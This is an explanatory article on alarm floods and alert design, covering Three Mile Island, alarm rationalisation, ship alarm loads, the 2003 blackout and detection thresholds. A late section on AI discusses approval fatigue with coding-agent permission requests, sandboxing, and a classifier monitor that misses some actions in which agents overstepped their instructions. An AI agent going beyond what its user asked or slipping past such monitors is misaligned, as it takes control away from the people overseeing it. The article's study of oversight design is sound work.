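# Alert design for automated systems: how warnings can overload an operator when automation fails

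## Why alerts crowd in when automation fails

Alert design is the part of human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) that deals with the signals an automated system sends to its operator, the person supervising it. The operator might be a pilot, a nurse, a driver, a control-room worker or an engineer on call for a website. An alert is any signal meant to draw the operator's attention to a condition, and an alarm is an alert that requires a timely response. Most of the time, the automation runs the process and the operator watches. When the automation fails or meets something it cannot handle, the operator has to step in, and in many systems dozens of alarms go off at the same time. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and commonly define it as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

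The accident that made the problem famous happened at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

At 4:00:36 a.m., with the plant's second reactor running at 97 per cent power, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators began to stop. Without that water there would soon be no steam, so the safety system shut down the turbine and the generator. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Everything had worked as designed up to that point, but the relief valve stuck open at thirteen seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough for it to close.

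Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were operating the control room at Three Mile Island when the first alarm sounded. Within minutes there were a hundred. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust later told the presidential commission on the accident, because it gave the crew nothing useful. The commission also found that the computer printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed. It printed alarms in order at a fixed speed, so when they came in faster than it could print, new ones had to wait in a growing queue. Operators could not use the printout to find out what had changed in the past minute.

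The operators also could not see that the valve was open. A light on the panel showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, but they took this to mean that the valve had shut. This was a silent failure, a failure of the automation that produces no alert, and it occurred amid a hundred alarms about other things.

There were indirect signs that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as evidence of this, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking slightly, and the shift supervisor put the reading down to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak, but the crew did not make the connection. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and in the first 100 minutes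 more than a third of the coolant system's capacity drained away.

The alarms were only part of the problem. The crew had been trained to keep one tank, the pressurizer, from filling completely with water. When its level rose, they cut back the emergency water that the core needed, and the commission held that training partly responsible for turning a minor event into a dangerous one. The panel also had no indicator for the valve's position, and fewer alarms would not have changed that. But the alarms made a bad situation harder to understand. The sump alarm, which mattered, came about ten minutes after a burst of alarms that had already led at least one operator to expect nothing useful from the panel.

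### How one fault sets off many alerts

A conventional alarm compares one measurement with one limit, but a fault usually leads to more than one event. In *Alarm initiated activities*, a chapter on how control-room staff handle alarms, the psychologist Neville Stanton complains that industrial systems focus on detecting single events and neglect what each event means for the operator's task.

The stuck valve shows how the effects spread. Steam and water ran into a drain tank. The tank filled, and at 4:15 the rising pressure burst a disc designed to give way. Water spread over the floor and into the sump, and the escaping heat raised the temperature and pressure inside the containment building. About an hour into the accident, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The radiation readings came after that. A plant with an alarm on each of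 those quantities will raise half a dozen or more alarms for one valve, spread over hours and mixed with those from the original pump failure. Stanton points out that cause and effect become very hard to tell apart in closely coupled plants with feedback loops. Even the order in which the alarms arrive is a poor guide to the cause, since a fast sensor far downstream can cross its limit before a slow one next to the fault.

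Alerts can also multiply when several functions take their data from one instrument. If the instrument fails, each function raises an alert about its own trouble. In each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, one faulty sensor set off several different cockpit warnings. Something similar happens in software operations. When a database slows down, every service that depends on it reports errors, and the engineer on call gets twenty messages, perhaps none of which mentions the database.

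Alerts also crowd in because engineers often set alarm limits separately, with normal running in mind. One engineer sets a low-flow alarm on a pump, and another sets an alarm for low steam pressure. Each limit is usually sensible by itself, but often nobody works out how many of these alarms will sound together when the plant shuts down, even though low flow and low steam pressure are both expected then. Teams also have an incentive to add alarms, because adding one in software costs almost nothing, while a team that leaves one out may have to answer for it after an accident. The investigation of the 1994 refinery explosion at Milford Haven in Wales found the same excess of alarms.

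Alerts also crowd in partly because automation can delay the signs of a failure. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control can camouflage a developing failure by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the control can no longer compensate. For example, an autopilot that compensates for a slow loss of power on one side keeps the aircraft level until it reaches the limit of the correction it can apply. The crew may then get the disconnection alarm, the roll and the falling airspeed almost at once.

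### The work of answering an alert

To respond to even one alarm, an operator has to notice it, interpret it, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, act, and check that the action worked. Stanton divides the work slightly differently (observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct, monitor) and illustrates the steps with a pump filling a tank.

The operator is setting up equipment further along the process when a tone sounds. Noticing the tone and cancelling it both take attention away from that job. The message indicates that the pump has overheated. Control desk engineers report that at this point they quickly decide whether to ignore the alarm, keep an eye on it, deal with it superficially, or look into it properly.

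Suppose the operator looks into it. The pump may have a physical fault, the storage vessel may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or somebody may have started the pump with the valve closed. The alarm does not list these possibilities. The operator has to think of them and keep them in working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, while going through the evidence for each. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, summarise the psychological literature as putting that store at about four items when a person has no chance to rehearse them. By that measure, four explanations for one hot pump would fill it. (Experienced operators do better, because they can treat a familiar pattern as a single item.)

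The operator then has to choose between stopping the pump and opening the valve. Stopping the pump protects it, but the tank then needs another supply. Opening the valve solves the problem if the valve was the cause. After acting, the operator has to remember, in the middle of other work, to check the pump from time to time until the alarm clears.

Stanton calls this account idealised, and it covers only one alarm. Stanton also reports that engineers who suspect an alarm needs investigation will often try to correct and cancel it first to see what happens. This is a low-risk test with a single alarm, but during a flood of alarms, each attempt changes the state of the plant that the operator is trying to diagnose.

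Cognitive load is the demand a task places on attention and working memory at a given moment. In an emergency it has two sources, which a designer should distinguish. One is the fault itself. At Three Mile Island, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. George Kunder, the technical support superintendent, who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never seen the two together. Anyone would have had to think hard about that combination, even with good alarms.

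The other source of work is the alerts themselves. Each one interrupts the operator, who may lose track of the current task, and someone has to silence and read it. If we assume that acknowledging and reading an alarm takes ten seconds, a hundred alarms take almost 17 minutes of one person's time before any diagnosis begins. Halving that assumption still leaves a delay of more than eight minutes. Contradictory signals add more work. The relief valve's light suggested that the valve was shut, while the drain pipe's temperature suggested that it was open. The operators had to explain one of these away, and they wrongly dismissed the temperature. A light wired to the valve's actual position would have prevented the contradiction.

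### Narrowed attention and lost awareness

People under this kind of load postpone some problems rather than just working through everything more slowly. Stanton describes experiments by Neville Moray and Ido Rotenberg (1989), who recorded where people looked while managing a simulated industrial process. While dealing with one fault, participants would not act on another, and they looked at an abnormal reading many times before doing anything about it. Moray and Rotenberg considered whether the evidence had been too weak or participants had failed to recognise the reading as abnormal, but concluded that participants most likely wanted to finish dealing with the first fault.

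Researchers call the tendency to take faults one at a time cognitive lockup. It can be the safer course even when it is not the most efficient, because a person who breaks off halfway through a repair may forget an important part of it. But it is dangerous when the second fault is worse than the first. A louder alarm might get the operator to switch to the second fault, or it might ruin a repair that was going well.

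Stress narrows attention further. According to the research that Conklin and colleagues review, moderate stress helps performance, but acute stress causes attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on a few sources of information and stops taking in the rest. Someone in that state can miss a genuine alert at the edge of the display without showing any outward sign of it.

In this way the operator loses situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose 1995 account became the standard one, divided it into perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. All three failed at Three Mile Island. Two panel lights showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. The crew noticed the heat in the drain pipe and the water in the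 sump but did not understand that both came from the relief valve. For more than four hours they worried about overfilling the system, when the real danger was that the core would run dry.

It is hard to say how much of that was tunnelling, because training that stressed the danger of a full pressurizer would also have led the crew to watch it, even without a hundred alarms.

### Why the person watching is badly placed to step in

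Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* remains the standard explanation of why an automated system can leave its operator poorly prepared for the one job that automation cannot do. The paper has fewer than three pages of text, according to a later review with the same title.

According to Bainbridge, designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, often with little thought for how to support them. The operator must monitor the automation and, if something goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over and steadying the process requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires a working knowledge of the process. Operators develop both through practice, but the automation now does most of the tasks that would give them that practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a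 practitioner's summary, adds that people need time to change from watching to controlling, and they have little time during a failure.

Monitoring does not keep the operator prepared. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even a motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The usual remedy is to have an alarm system do the watching, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. Leaving the monitoring to less skilled staff does not help either because, according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

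The experimental evidence is less one-sided than the argument. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel (1981), whose work Stanton also reviews, compared people who controlled a system by hand with people who only watched it run. The manual controllers kept their mental picture of the system up to date by steering it, but they had to look for failures at the same time. The monitors only had to look for failures, but their picture of the system was less current. Which group detected failures better depended largely on the workload. Moray suggested that operators who know a system very well are less likely to discover an abnormal state, because they predict the readings from experience instead of looking at them. More practice at the controls therefore helps operators take over, but it does not guarantee that they will spot the failure.

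When automation fails, the flood of alerts reaches an operator who may have had little to do for hours and whose picture of the process is out of date. An alert that would suit someone already at the controls may leave this operator still having to work out most of what is happening.

David Woods, an American researcher, studied fault management in spacecraft and power plants. In *The Alarm Problem and Directed Attention in Dynamic Fault Management* (1995), he treats an alarm as a way of directing the operator's attention, much as one colleague might point something out to another. The operator has to judge whether to follow the alarm or carry on with the current task, and that judgement also takes attention. If the operator has to stop work to make it, the alarm has interrupted the task even if it turns out to be unimportant.

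Woods therefore wanted alarms to carry partial information that an operator can pick up without leaving the current task. In an operating theatre, for example, the pitch of the pulse tone falls as the patient's blood oxygen falls, so an anaesthetist can hear that something has changed and roughly how serious it is while looking at something else. A generic buzzer carries no such information, and when a hundred sound at once, the operator can't tell from them where to direct attention.

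Stanton similarly argues that unless a problem needs immediate action, the alarm system should show that the problem is pending and let the operator choose when to deal with it. The weakness of this advice is cognitive lockup, in which an operator absorbed in one fault can leave other problems unattended for a very long time.

### What AI changes

A conventional alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit, so the operator can check that measurement. A predictive model can trigger an alert before any measurement is abnormal. For example, a hospital system may warn that a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next few hours while every bedside reading is acceptable, which leaves the nurse with no abnormal value from which to start a diagnosis. The alert is also harder to check afterwards, because if the nurse acts and the patient stays well, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the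 treatment worked or the alert was false.

An experienced operator can recognise a fixed alarm message at a glance. A message written by a language model may explain far more, but the operator has to read it afresh each time. Conklin and colleagues describe the extreme case in computer security, where AI systems investigate suspicious events and produce step-by-step reasoning for a person to review, faster than anyone can read it. Their example is a submarine technician who handles the combat system and, in the arrangement they imagine, also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. On that display, signs of a real intrusion appear in the same list as an outdated-printer notice and a low-disk warning.

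One proposed remedy is software that selects which alerts the technician sees. It would estimate the crew's load from data the submarine already records, such as depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it manoeuvres. It would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so minor alerts would wait. During a routine communications window, load is low and exposure is high, so more alerts would get through. For each event, the software could handle it and log it, show the technician the single riskiest step of the reasoning, show all the reasoning, or pass the event to specialists ashore when the submarine can reach them.

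Nobody has tested this design. Its central claim is that such data can predict when people's reviewing gets worse, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. They warn that hiding more alerts under load could train the technician to approve whatever remains without thinking. They also leave some signals out of the load estimate, including how fast the display changes, because an attacker might be able to manipulate them. They would keep everything the software handled by itself for later audit and require the technician to review a sample at intervals. The audit helps only afterwards, so during the watch a technician looking at a quiet screen cannot immediately tell whether nothing has happened or the software has deferred an alert.

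## Deciding which events deserve an alert

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations try to prevent alarm floods through alarm rationalisation, in which they review their alarms one by one and remove those that an operator could not use. The international standard for this is IEC 62682, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted from an American standard, ISA-18.2. Its current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Many companies also follow EEMUA 191, a British guide now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

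Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out, but many existing alarms do not.

### The review, step by step

Before the review, the company writes an alarm philosophy, a document on how it will judge alarms and assign priorities. It then assembles a team with a facilitator and experts from several disciplines, and asks the operators for their views. At a new plant, the team takes candidate alarms from hazard studies and piping diagrams. An existing plant already has an alarm database, but the reason for a given alarm is often unclear, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

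For each candidate, the team asks:

- What happens if the operator ignores it? If the answer is "nothing much", it should not be an alarm.
- What should the operator do? "Be aware" does not count. The answer has to be an action, such as opening a valve or starting a pump.
- How long does the operator have? The time runs from the alarm to the last moment at which the action still works.
- Could a machine do it instead? If the right action is always the same, or has to happen within seconds, a person may be the wrong choice.

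The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| What the team finds | What it installs |
|---|---|
| Harm follows if nobody acts, the operator has a defined response, and there is time for it | An alarm |
| Somebody should know or act, but not soon | A quiet notice on a display or work list |
| Nobody needs to act, but the record may help later | A log entry |
| A machine can act reliably, or a person would be too slow | An automatic action, with an alarm if it fails and a person can still help |

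EEMUA has a flowchart for sorting events in a similar way, though it uses "alert" more narrowly, to mean one kind of signal that doesn't qualify as an alarm.

Under the process industry's main safety standard, a company can normally claim that an alarm and the operator who responds to it reduce a risk by a factor of ten at most. In effect, the company has to assume that they will fail at least one time in ten. Any hazard that needs more protection than that also needs an automatic safeguard.

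But automatic actions can do harm too. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, describes how the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion off Norway in 2019. Its generators were running with very little oil in their sumps. When the ship rolled in heavy weather, sensors detected low oil pressure and shut the generators down to protect them. The crew could not override the shutdown, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of the rocks.

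*Viking Sky* also shows how a review can go wrong. Between 5:00 and 9:04 that morning, the running generators raised 18 low-oil alarms, and each cleared within seconds of the crew accepting it. A team looking at any one of them could reasonably have called it a nuisance and removed it, but together they showed that the sumps needed oil. A team should therefore find out why an alarm keeps repeating before removing it.

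### A worked example: an overheating engine

Schliemann-Haug mentions an auxiliary engine that overheats and needs extra cooling water, which an engineer supplies by opening a valve by hand. Suppose a review team is considering a high-temperature alarm for this engine. The numbers below are illustrative.

If nobody acts, the engine will shut itself down at 97°C and the ship will lose a generator. If the shutdown also fails, the engine may blow its head gasket. The operator has a clear response, which is to go to the machinery space and open the valve.

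The proposed alarm sounds at 85°C and the temperature rises by one degree a minute, so the team calculates that the engine will shut down 12 minutes after the alarm. Cooling water takes two minutes to reach the engine and stop the rise, so the engineer has to open the valve within ten minutes of the alarm. The team estimates that this will take seven minutes: one to notice and read the alarm, two to diagnose the problem, three to reach the valve through a watertight door, and one to open it.

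Seven is less than ten, but it leaves little room for a bad day. An American standard for nuclear plants, ANSI/ANS-58.8, defines the margin as

margin = (time available − time needed) ÷ time available

and requires at least 50 per cent when designers are working from estimates. Here the margin is (10 − 7) ÷ 10, or 30 per cent. If the team moves the alarm down to 81°C, the engineer has 14 minutes and the margin rises to exactly 50 per cent. The cost is that the engine might reach 81°C on a hot day with nothing wrong, and the alarm would then be false.

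The minimum time an alarm should give the operator to respond is partly a convention. Practitioners told Schliemann-Haug that alarm philosophies typically set it at ten minutes, and specialist firms report that alarms allowing less than five are rarely kept after a review.

A temperature-controlled valve could open automatically, so the engineer would need an alarm only when the valve was fully open and the temperature was still rising. However, the valve would also compensate for a slowly clogging cooler and hide the fault, which is the camouflage Bainbridge warned about. The team could log the valve's position and send the engineers a quiet notice if it stayed almost fully open for a whole day.

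An engine's low-flow alarm for cooling water has the same cause and calls for the same response as its temperature alarm, so the team would keep whichever gives the earlier reliable warning. If a standby pump starts automatically and works, the system should log the event without an alert. A reminder to clean the cooler next month belongs on the maintenance list. The temperature alarm should be active only while the engine is running or cooling down.

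For each alarm it keeps, the team records the limit, the consequence, the response, the time available and the priority in a master database. It can then replay the past month's alarms with its changes applied to see how many fewer would have sounded. The replay can't show whether the operator will one day need an alarm that the team removed.

A full review takes a lot of time. If an existing plant's figures are mostly acceptable, the IChemE Safety Centre accepts the shortcut of fixing the few alarms that repeat most often.

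### Setting the priority

When several alarms sound together, their priorities help the operator choose where to start. The usual method sets priority using two answers from the review, how bad the consequence is and how much time the operator has. EEMUA's guide includes a matrix of severity against time to the consequence. A severe consequence in five minutes gets the highest priority, while the same consequence in an hour gets a lower one because the operator can safely deal with something else first.

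An overheating generator engine might get a medium priority if the ship's other generators can carry the load. Losing that generator could matter far more during a harbour approach, but most ships' alarm systems would show the same priority in both cases. Under European guidance on airliner cockpits, designers may raise an alert's urgency depending on the phase of flight, and are expected to test alerts in combination as well as singly.

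Teams often set alarm priorities too high. One reason, according to Kim VanCamp, a product manager at the control-system supplier Emerson and a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, is that they assume every later protection will fail too. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) recommends judging the direct consequence of ignoring the alarm instead. If a team assumes that every protection fails, an overheating engine leads to a lost generator, then a blackout, then a grounding. Almost any alarm on a ship can lead to a grounding if enough else goes wrong, and if every alarm has top priority, the priorities don't help the operator decide which one to handle first.

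### How many alarms are too many?

The standards also set benchmarks for the whole alarm system. The figures below are for one operator's console and come from the 2014 edition of IEC 62682.

| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average per hour | About 6 is very likely acceptable; about 12 is the most that is manageable |
| Average per ten minutes | About 1 is very likely acceptable; about 2 is the most that is manageable |
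| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | About 1 per cent |
| Time in flood | About 1 per cent |
| Split across priorities | About 80 per cent low, 15 per cent medium, 5 per cent high |

ISA-18.2 has the same figures. The 2022 edition of IEC 62682 made only minor technical changes, although Schliemann-Haug notes that it has fewer measures than its predecessor. EEMUA 191 has the same averages and priority split, but it has allowed more alarms in the worst ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre, working from the 2013 edition, gives the figure as 20 alarms, which the centre rates as sub-optimal. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 keeps tables for average rates, upsets and priorities, and also grades alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded.

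These numbers are less scientific than they look. VanCamp, a committee member whose employer sells alarm software, acknowledges that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that researchers still need to validate them with studies of operators. VanCamp also found that the measures had changed little in the 15 years since EEMUA first published them.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on what people mean by "dealing with" an alarm. EEMUA gives a formula for workload:

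W = R × T

where R is the rate of alarms and T is the average time that each one takes. If an alarm takes 30 seconds, 12 an hour occupy six minutes, or 10 per cent of the operator's time. But the IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm per ten minutes by assuming that an operator needs ten minutes to assess the situation, act and see the process recover. At ten minutes each, 12 alarms an hour would take two hours. The operator can overlap some of that work, since part of it is waiting, but the "maximum manageable" rate could mean anything from a light load to an impossible one. I would treat the benchmarks as a way to spot a bad system, since meeting them does not prove that a system is good.

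An average also hides the worst moments. VanCamp describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour over several weeks, which is above the benchmark but not worrying. Outside floods the rate was 7.9 an hour, and during floods it was 100.7. Those figures imply that the operator spent about 9 per cent of the period in flood. Even the 1 per cent limit allows more than seven hours of flooding in a 30-day month, and all of them could fall on the same day. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA 191* (2014) describes one answer, which is to judge steady running by the average alarm rate and upsets by the rate in the worst ten minutes of each day, averaged over the month.

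### Alarm loads on ships

Schliemann-Haug's team visited 15 ships and questioned 65 watchkeeping officers. On two modern passenger ships, observers also stood on the bridge for a whole voyage and wrote down every alarm by hand, because no single system recorded them all.

The first voyage lasted just under 16 hours in calm seas. The bridge received 352 alarms and the engine control room received 728. The engine control room averaged 46 alarms an hour, nearly four times the IEC maximum. The sister ship's bridge received only 105 alarms on a similar voyage. Its captain had chosen more relaxed settings for the navigation systems, but the ports and traffic also differed, so the settings may explain only part of the gap. On both ships, bridge alarms peaked around departure, arrival and busy shipping lanes, when the officers most needed to concentrate.

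In a third recording, made during a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, the bridge received 163 alarms in two hours and 41 minutes. The officers guessed that there had been 50 to 70. They were mostly looking out of the window while a quartermaster went round muting the alarms. A chief mate said that one common navigation alert contributed nothing.

The officers' questionnaire answers suggest that many of these alarms would fail a review. Of the ten alarms they saw most often in normal running, they said that 29 per cent required action. Another 21 per cent led them to watch something closely, and they read and quickly forgot 23 per cent.

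An alarm system can meet a time-based benchmark and still subject operators to many severe floods. One older cargo ferry was in flood for only 0.42 per cent of the time, well within the benchmark, but its engineers went through 218 floods. The longest lasted an hour, and the worst ten minutes brought 282 alarms.

The IEC figures may even allow too many alarms for ships, because a ship's engineer may have to leave the control room and find a valve, while an operator in a modern process plant can often respond from the control desk. But heavy alarm loads are not inevitable at sea. On a chemical tanker, the researchers counted three engine-room alarms in an eight-hour period that included a departure and an arrival.

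Lloyd's Register followed this with a study of 11 ships and more than 40 million alarm-related events. The worst ten minutes brought 4,691 alarms, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026). Fewer than half of the ships kept below 30 alarms an hour, a much looser limit than the IEC's average of 12. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39 per cent of the load on average.

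That concentration makes the problem easier to fix than it looks. A pilot project on one cruise ship cut alarms by almost half in six months, mainly by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing equipment. Lloyd's Register also sells advice on alarm management, so it has an interest in the result. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) quotes Lloyd's Register researchers as warning that removing alarms or adjusting settings before fixing the process could mask the underlying fault.

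On many ships, engineers silence a repeating alarm without acknowledging it, which keeps it from sounding again even if the condition becomes serious.

### Applying the test to AI

A learned detector is a model that finds unusual patterns in data instead of comparing one reading with one limit. Suppose one monitors 40 sensors on a compressor and flags their combined behaviour as abnormal. The operator doesn't know what will happen if nobody acts, what to do, or how much time there is, so by the usual test this is not an alarm.

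It would be a mistake to discard an anomaly detector's alert because it doesn't identify the fault, since the detector is meant to catch faults that nobody listed in advance. It is better to plan a response that works without a diagnosis. For example, the alert could go to a maintenance engineer, who would have an hour to check the three sensors that contributed most to it. Similarly, when a hospital's model gives a patient a high risk score for deterioration, a nurse might repeat the vital signs within 15 minutes and call a doctor if any has worsened. If the ward cannot spare anyone to do that, the alert will add work without helping the patient.

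Software agents raise another kind of alert, a request for permission. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user before editing a file or running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of these requests.

The 93 per cent approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones. Perhaps the users checked every action and 93 per cent were fine. But somebody who approves more than nine requests in ten has little reason to read the next one carefully. These requests differ from alarms in that the agent normally waits if the user ignores one, so the main harm from delay is lost time. Yet each request interrupts the user much as an alarm would.

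Anthropic has made two changes in response to the review's last question, whether a machine could do the task instead. The first is sandboxing, in which the operating system restricts the files an agent can change and the websites it can reach. Within those limits, the agent works without asking for permission. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. A sandbox does not need to judge each command, but it also does not stop a foolish one within those limits, such as a command that deletes the user's own work.

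The other change, auto mode, hands many approvals to a second AI model, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Whether that is better than human approval depends on the person, but it is clearly better than approving everything automatically, which many users were already doing. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent.

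Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This saves effort, but it leaves them monitoring, which people do badly when little happens. For a few actions, such as deleting a production database or sending money, it makes sense to keep a request the user must answer and make it look different from routine ones.

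### When the alarms stop

The opposite danger is that an operator hears no alert and assumes all is well. This helped cause the largest blackout in North American history on 14 August 2003.

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, ran its part of the grid from a control room near Akron. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software there stopped working, with no indication that it had failed. The operators, who relied on alarms to learn when something had changed, still saw some data on their screens and carried on as normal.

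At 2:32 p.m. a neighbouring company phoned about a transmission line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it. The main server that ran the alarm software failed at 2:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. These failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server but did not tell the operators that the alarms were out. The restart did not restore the alarms.

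Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The operators learned of the trouble mainly from phone calls and did not recognise until about 3:42 that their alarm system had failed. Shortly after 4:05 another major line disconnected, and the outages spread uncontrollably. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

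The joint American and Canadian investigation also blamed overgrown trees, poor planning and weak oversight by the regional grid coordinator. Even with these problems, working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to reduce the load on the remaining lines, including by cutting power to some customers in the Cleveland and Akron area.

An alarm that reports a failure of the alarm system easily passes the review. Operators who ignore it will be relying on alarms that will not come, and the defined response is to check the lines directly, phone neighbouring control rooms and bring in more staff. Because the failed software cannot deliver this alarm, designers use a separate device that monitors a regular signal from the alarm system, often called a heartbeat, and sounds when the signal stops. The signal has to come from the alarm process itself, because a server can keep running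 and responding to the network long after it has stopped raising alarms. The warning has to reach the operators as well as the computer staff.

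## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed events

The team reviewing the overheating engine lowered its alarm threshold from 85°C to 81°C to give the engineer more time. This increased the risk of false alarms, whereas a higher threshold would miss more real failures. Designers face the same choice whenever an alarm compares an uncertain measurement with a limit, or when they decide how high an AI model's risk score must be before the system interrupts the operator. Signal detection theory, a statistical method that grew out of work on radar, lets them calculate how many errors of each kind a threshold will cause.

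### Two overlapping curves

As an illustration, suppose the engineers collect two sets of temperature readings. The first set, taken while the engine is running normally, averages 75°C, with about two-thirds of the readings within four degrees of that. The second, taken ten minutes after the cooling begins to fail, averages 85°C with the same spread. On a graph, each set forms a bell-shaped curve, and the two curves overlap. A reading of 80°C could come from a healthy engine in the tropics or a failing one in cold water.

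The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the alarm sounds for every reading to the right of it. If the engine is failing, a reading to the right of the line is a hit and one to the left is a miss. If the engine is healthy, a reading to the right is a false alarm and one to the left is a correct rejection.

With the line at 80°C, the alarm catches 89 per cent of failures and sounds on 11 per cent of the checks on a healthy engine. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the engineers need a better measurement, perhaps one that combines temperature with the flow of cooling water, so that the curves overlap less. Researchers measure the separation between the curves with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the spread. Here it is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5.

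### The cheapest threshold

A designer who knows what each error costs can work out where the line should go. Assume that correct outcomes cost nothing. At any given reading, sounding the alarm costs something only if the engine is healthy, and staying silent costs something only if it is failing. The alarm should therefore sound when

chance of a failure × cost of a miss > chance of no failure × cost of a false alarm

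Both chances depend on how common failures are and on how well the reading fits a failing engine compared with a healthy one. The likelihood ratio expresses that fit. It is the height of the failure curve at that reading divided by the height of the normal curve. Rearranging the inequality gives the usual rule, which is to sound the alarm when the likelihood ratio is greater than

(probability of no event ÷ probability of event) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

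Suppose the engine is failing on one check in 1,000, so the first bracket equals 999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the product is almost exactly 1, and the best threshold is where the curves cross.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Failures caught | Healthy checks that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.7°C | 63% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 80.0°C | 89% | 11% |
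| 10,000 | 76.3°C | 98.5% | 37% |

Healthy checks outnumber failures by 999 to one, so only about one in 120 alarms would be real if the threshold were 80°C. This is still the best setting in the middle row according to the formula, because a false alarm is so much less harmful than a miss.

The formula doesn't account for how operators' responses change after repeated false alarms. Suppose engineers get so tired of an alarm set at 80°C that they act on it only half the time. They would then deal with about 45 per cent of failures. If they acted on 90 per cent of the alarms at 83.7°C, they would deal with 57 per cent, even though the alarm detects fewer failures at that setting. The harm from a false alarm includes its effect on how people respond to the next one, which a designer can find out only by studying operators.

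Wiczorek and Meyer report in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* that people often rely too little on alarm systems, so the person and the alarm together tell real events from false alarms less well than the alarm would alone. They suggest that operators may be overconfident in their own judgement, trust the alarm too little, or both.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

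The base rate is the proportion of the system's checks in which the event is present. When the base rate is low, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms.

A detector might catch 95 per cent of real events (its sensitivity) and stay silent on 95 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong (its specificity). If one check in 1,000 involves a real event, 100,000 checks will include 100 events, and the detector will catch 95 of them. It will also raise 4,995 false alarms, which is 5 per cent of the other 99,900 checks. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is therefore 95 out of 5,090, or 1.9 per cent.

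The table shows the effects of moving the threshold or using a better detector. The rows with a changed threshold assume two bell-shaped curves of equal width, as in the engine example.

| Change | Events caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Lower threshold | 99 | about 16,750 | 0.6% |
| Higher threshold | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| Better detector, 99% specificity | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
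| Better detector, 99.9% specificity | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Lowering the threshold catches four more events and adds nearly 11,800 false alarms, or about 2,900 for each extra event. That may be worth it if the event is a reactor leak and a computer can check the alerts, but no nurse or control-room operator could keep up with them. Better specificity helps far more. Even if a detector caught 99 per cent of events with no extra false alarms, only 1.9 per cent of its alerts would be correct, because almost all of them would come from the 99,900 checks where nothing is wrong.

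A designer who can't improve the detector can sometimes limit it to conditions in which the event is more likely. If one check in 20 involved a real event, half of the same detector's alerts would be true. That is one reason to activate an engine's temperature alarm only while the engine is running or cooling down. However, the detector will miss anything that happens outside those conditions.

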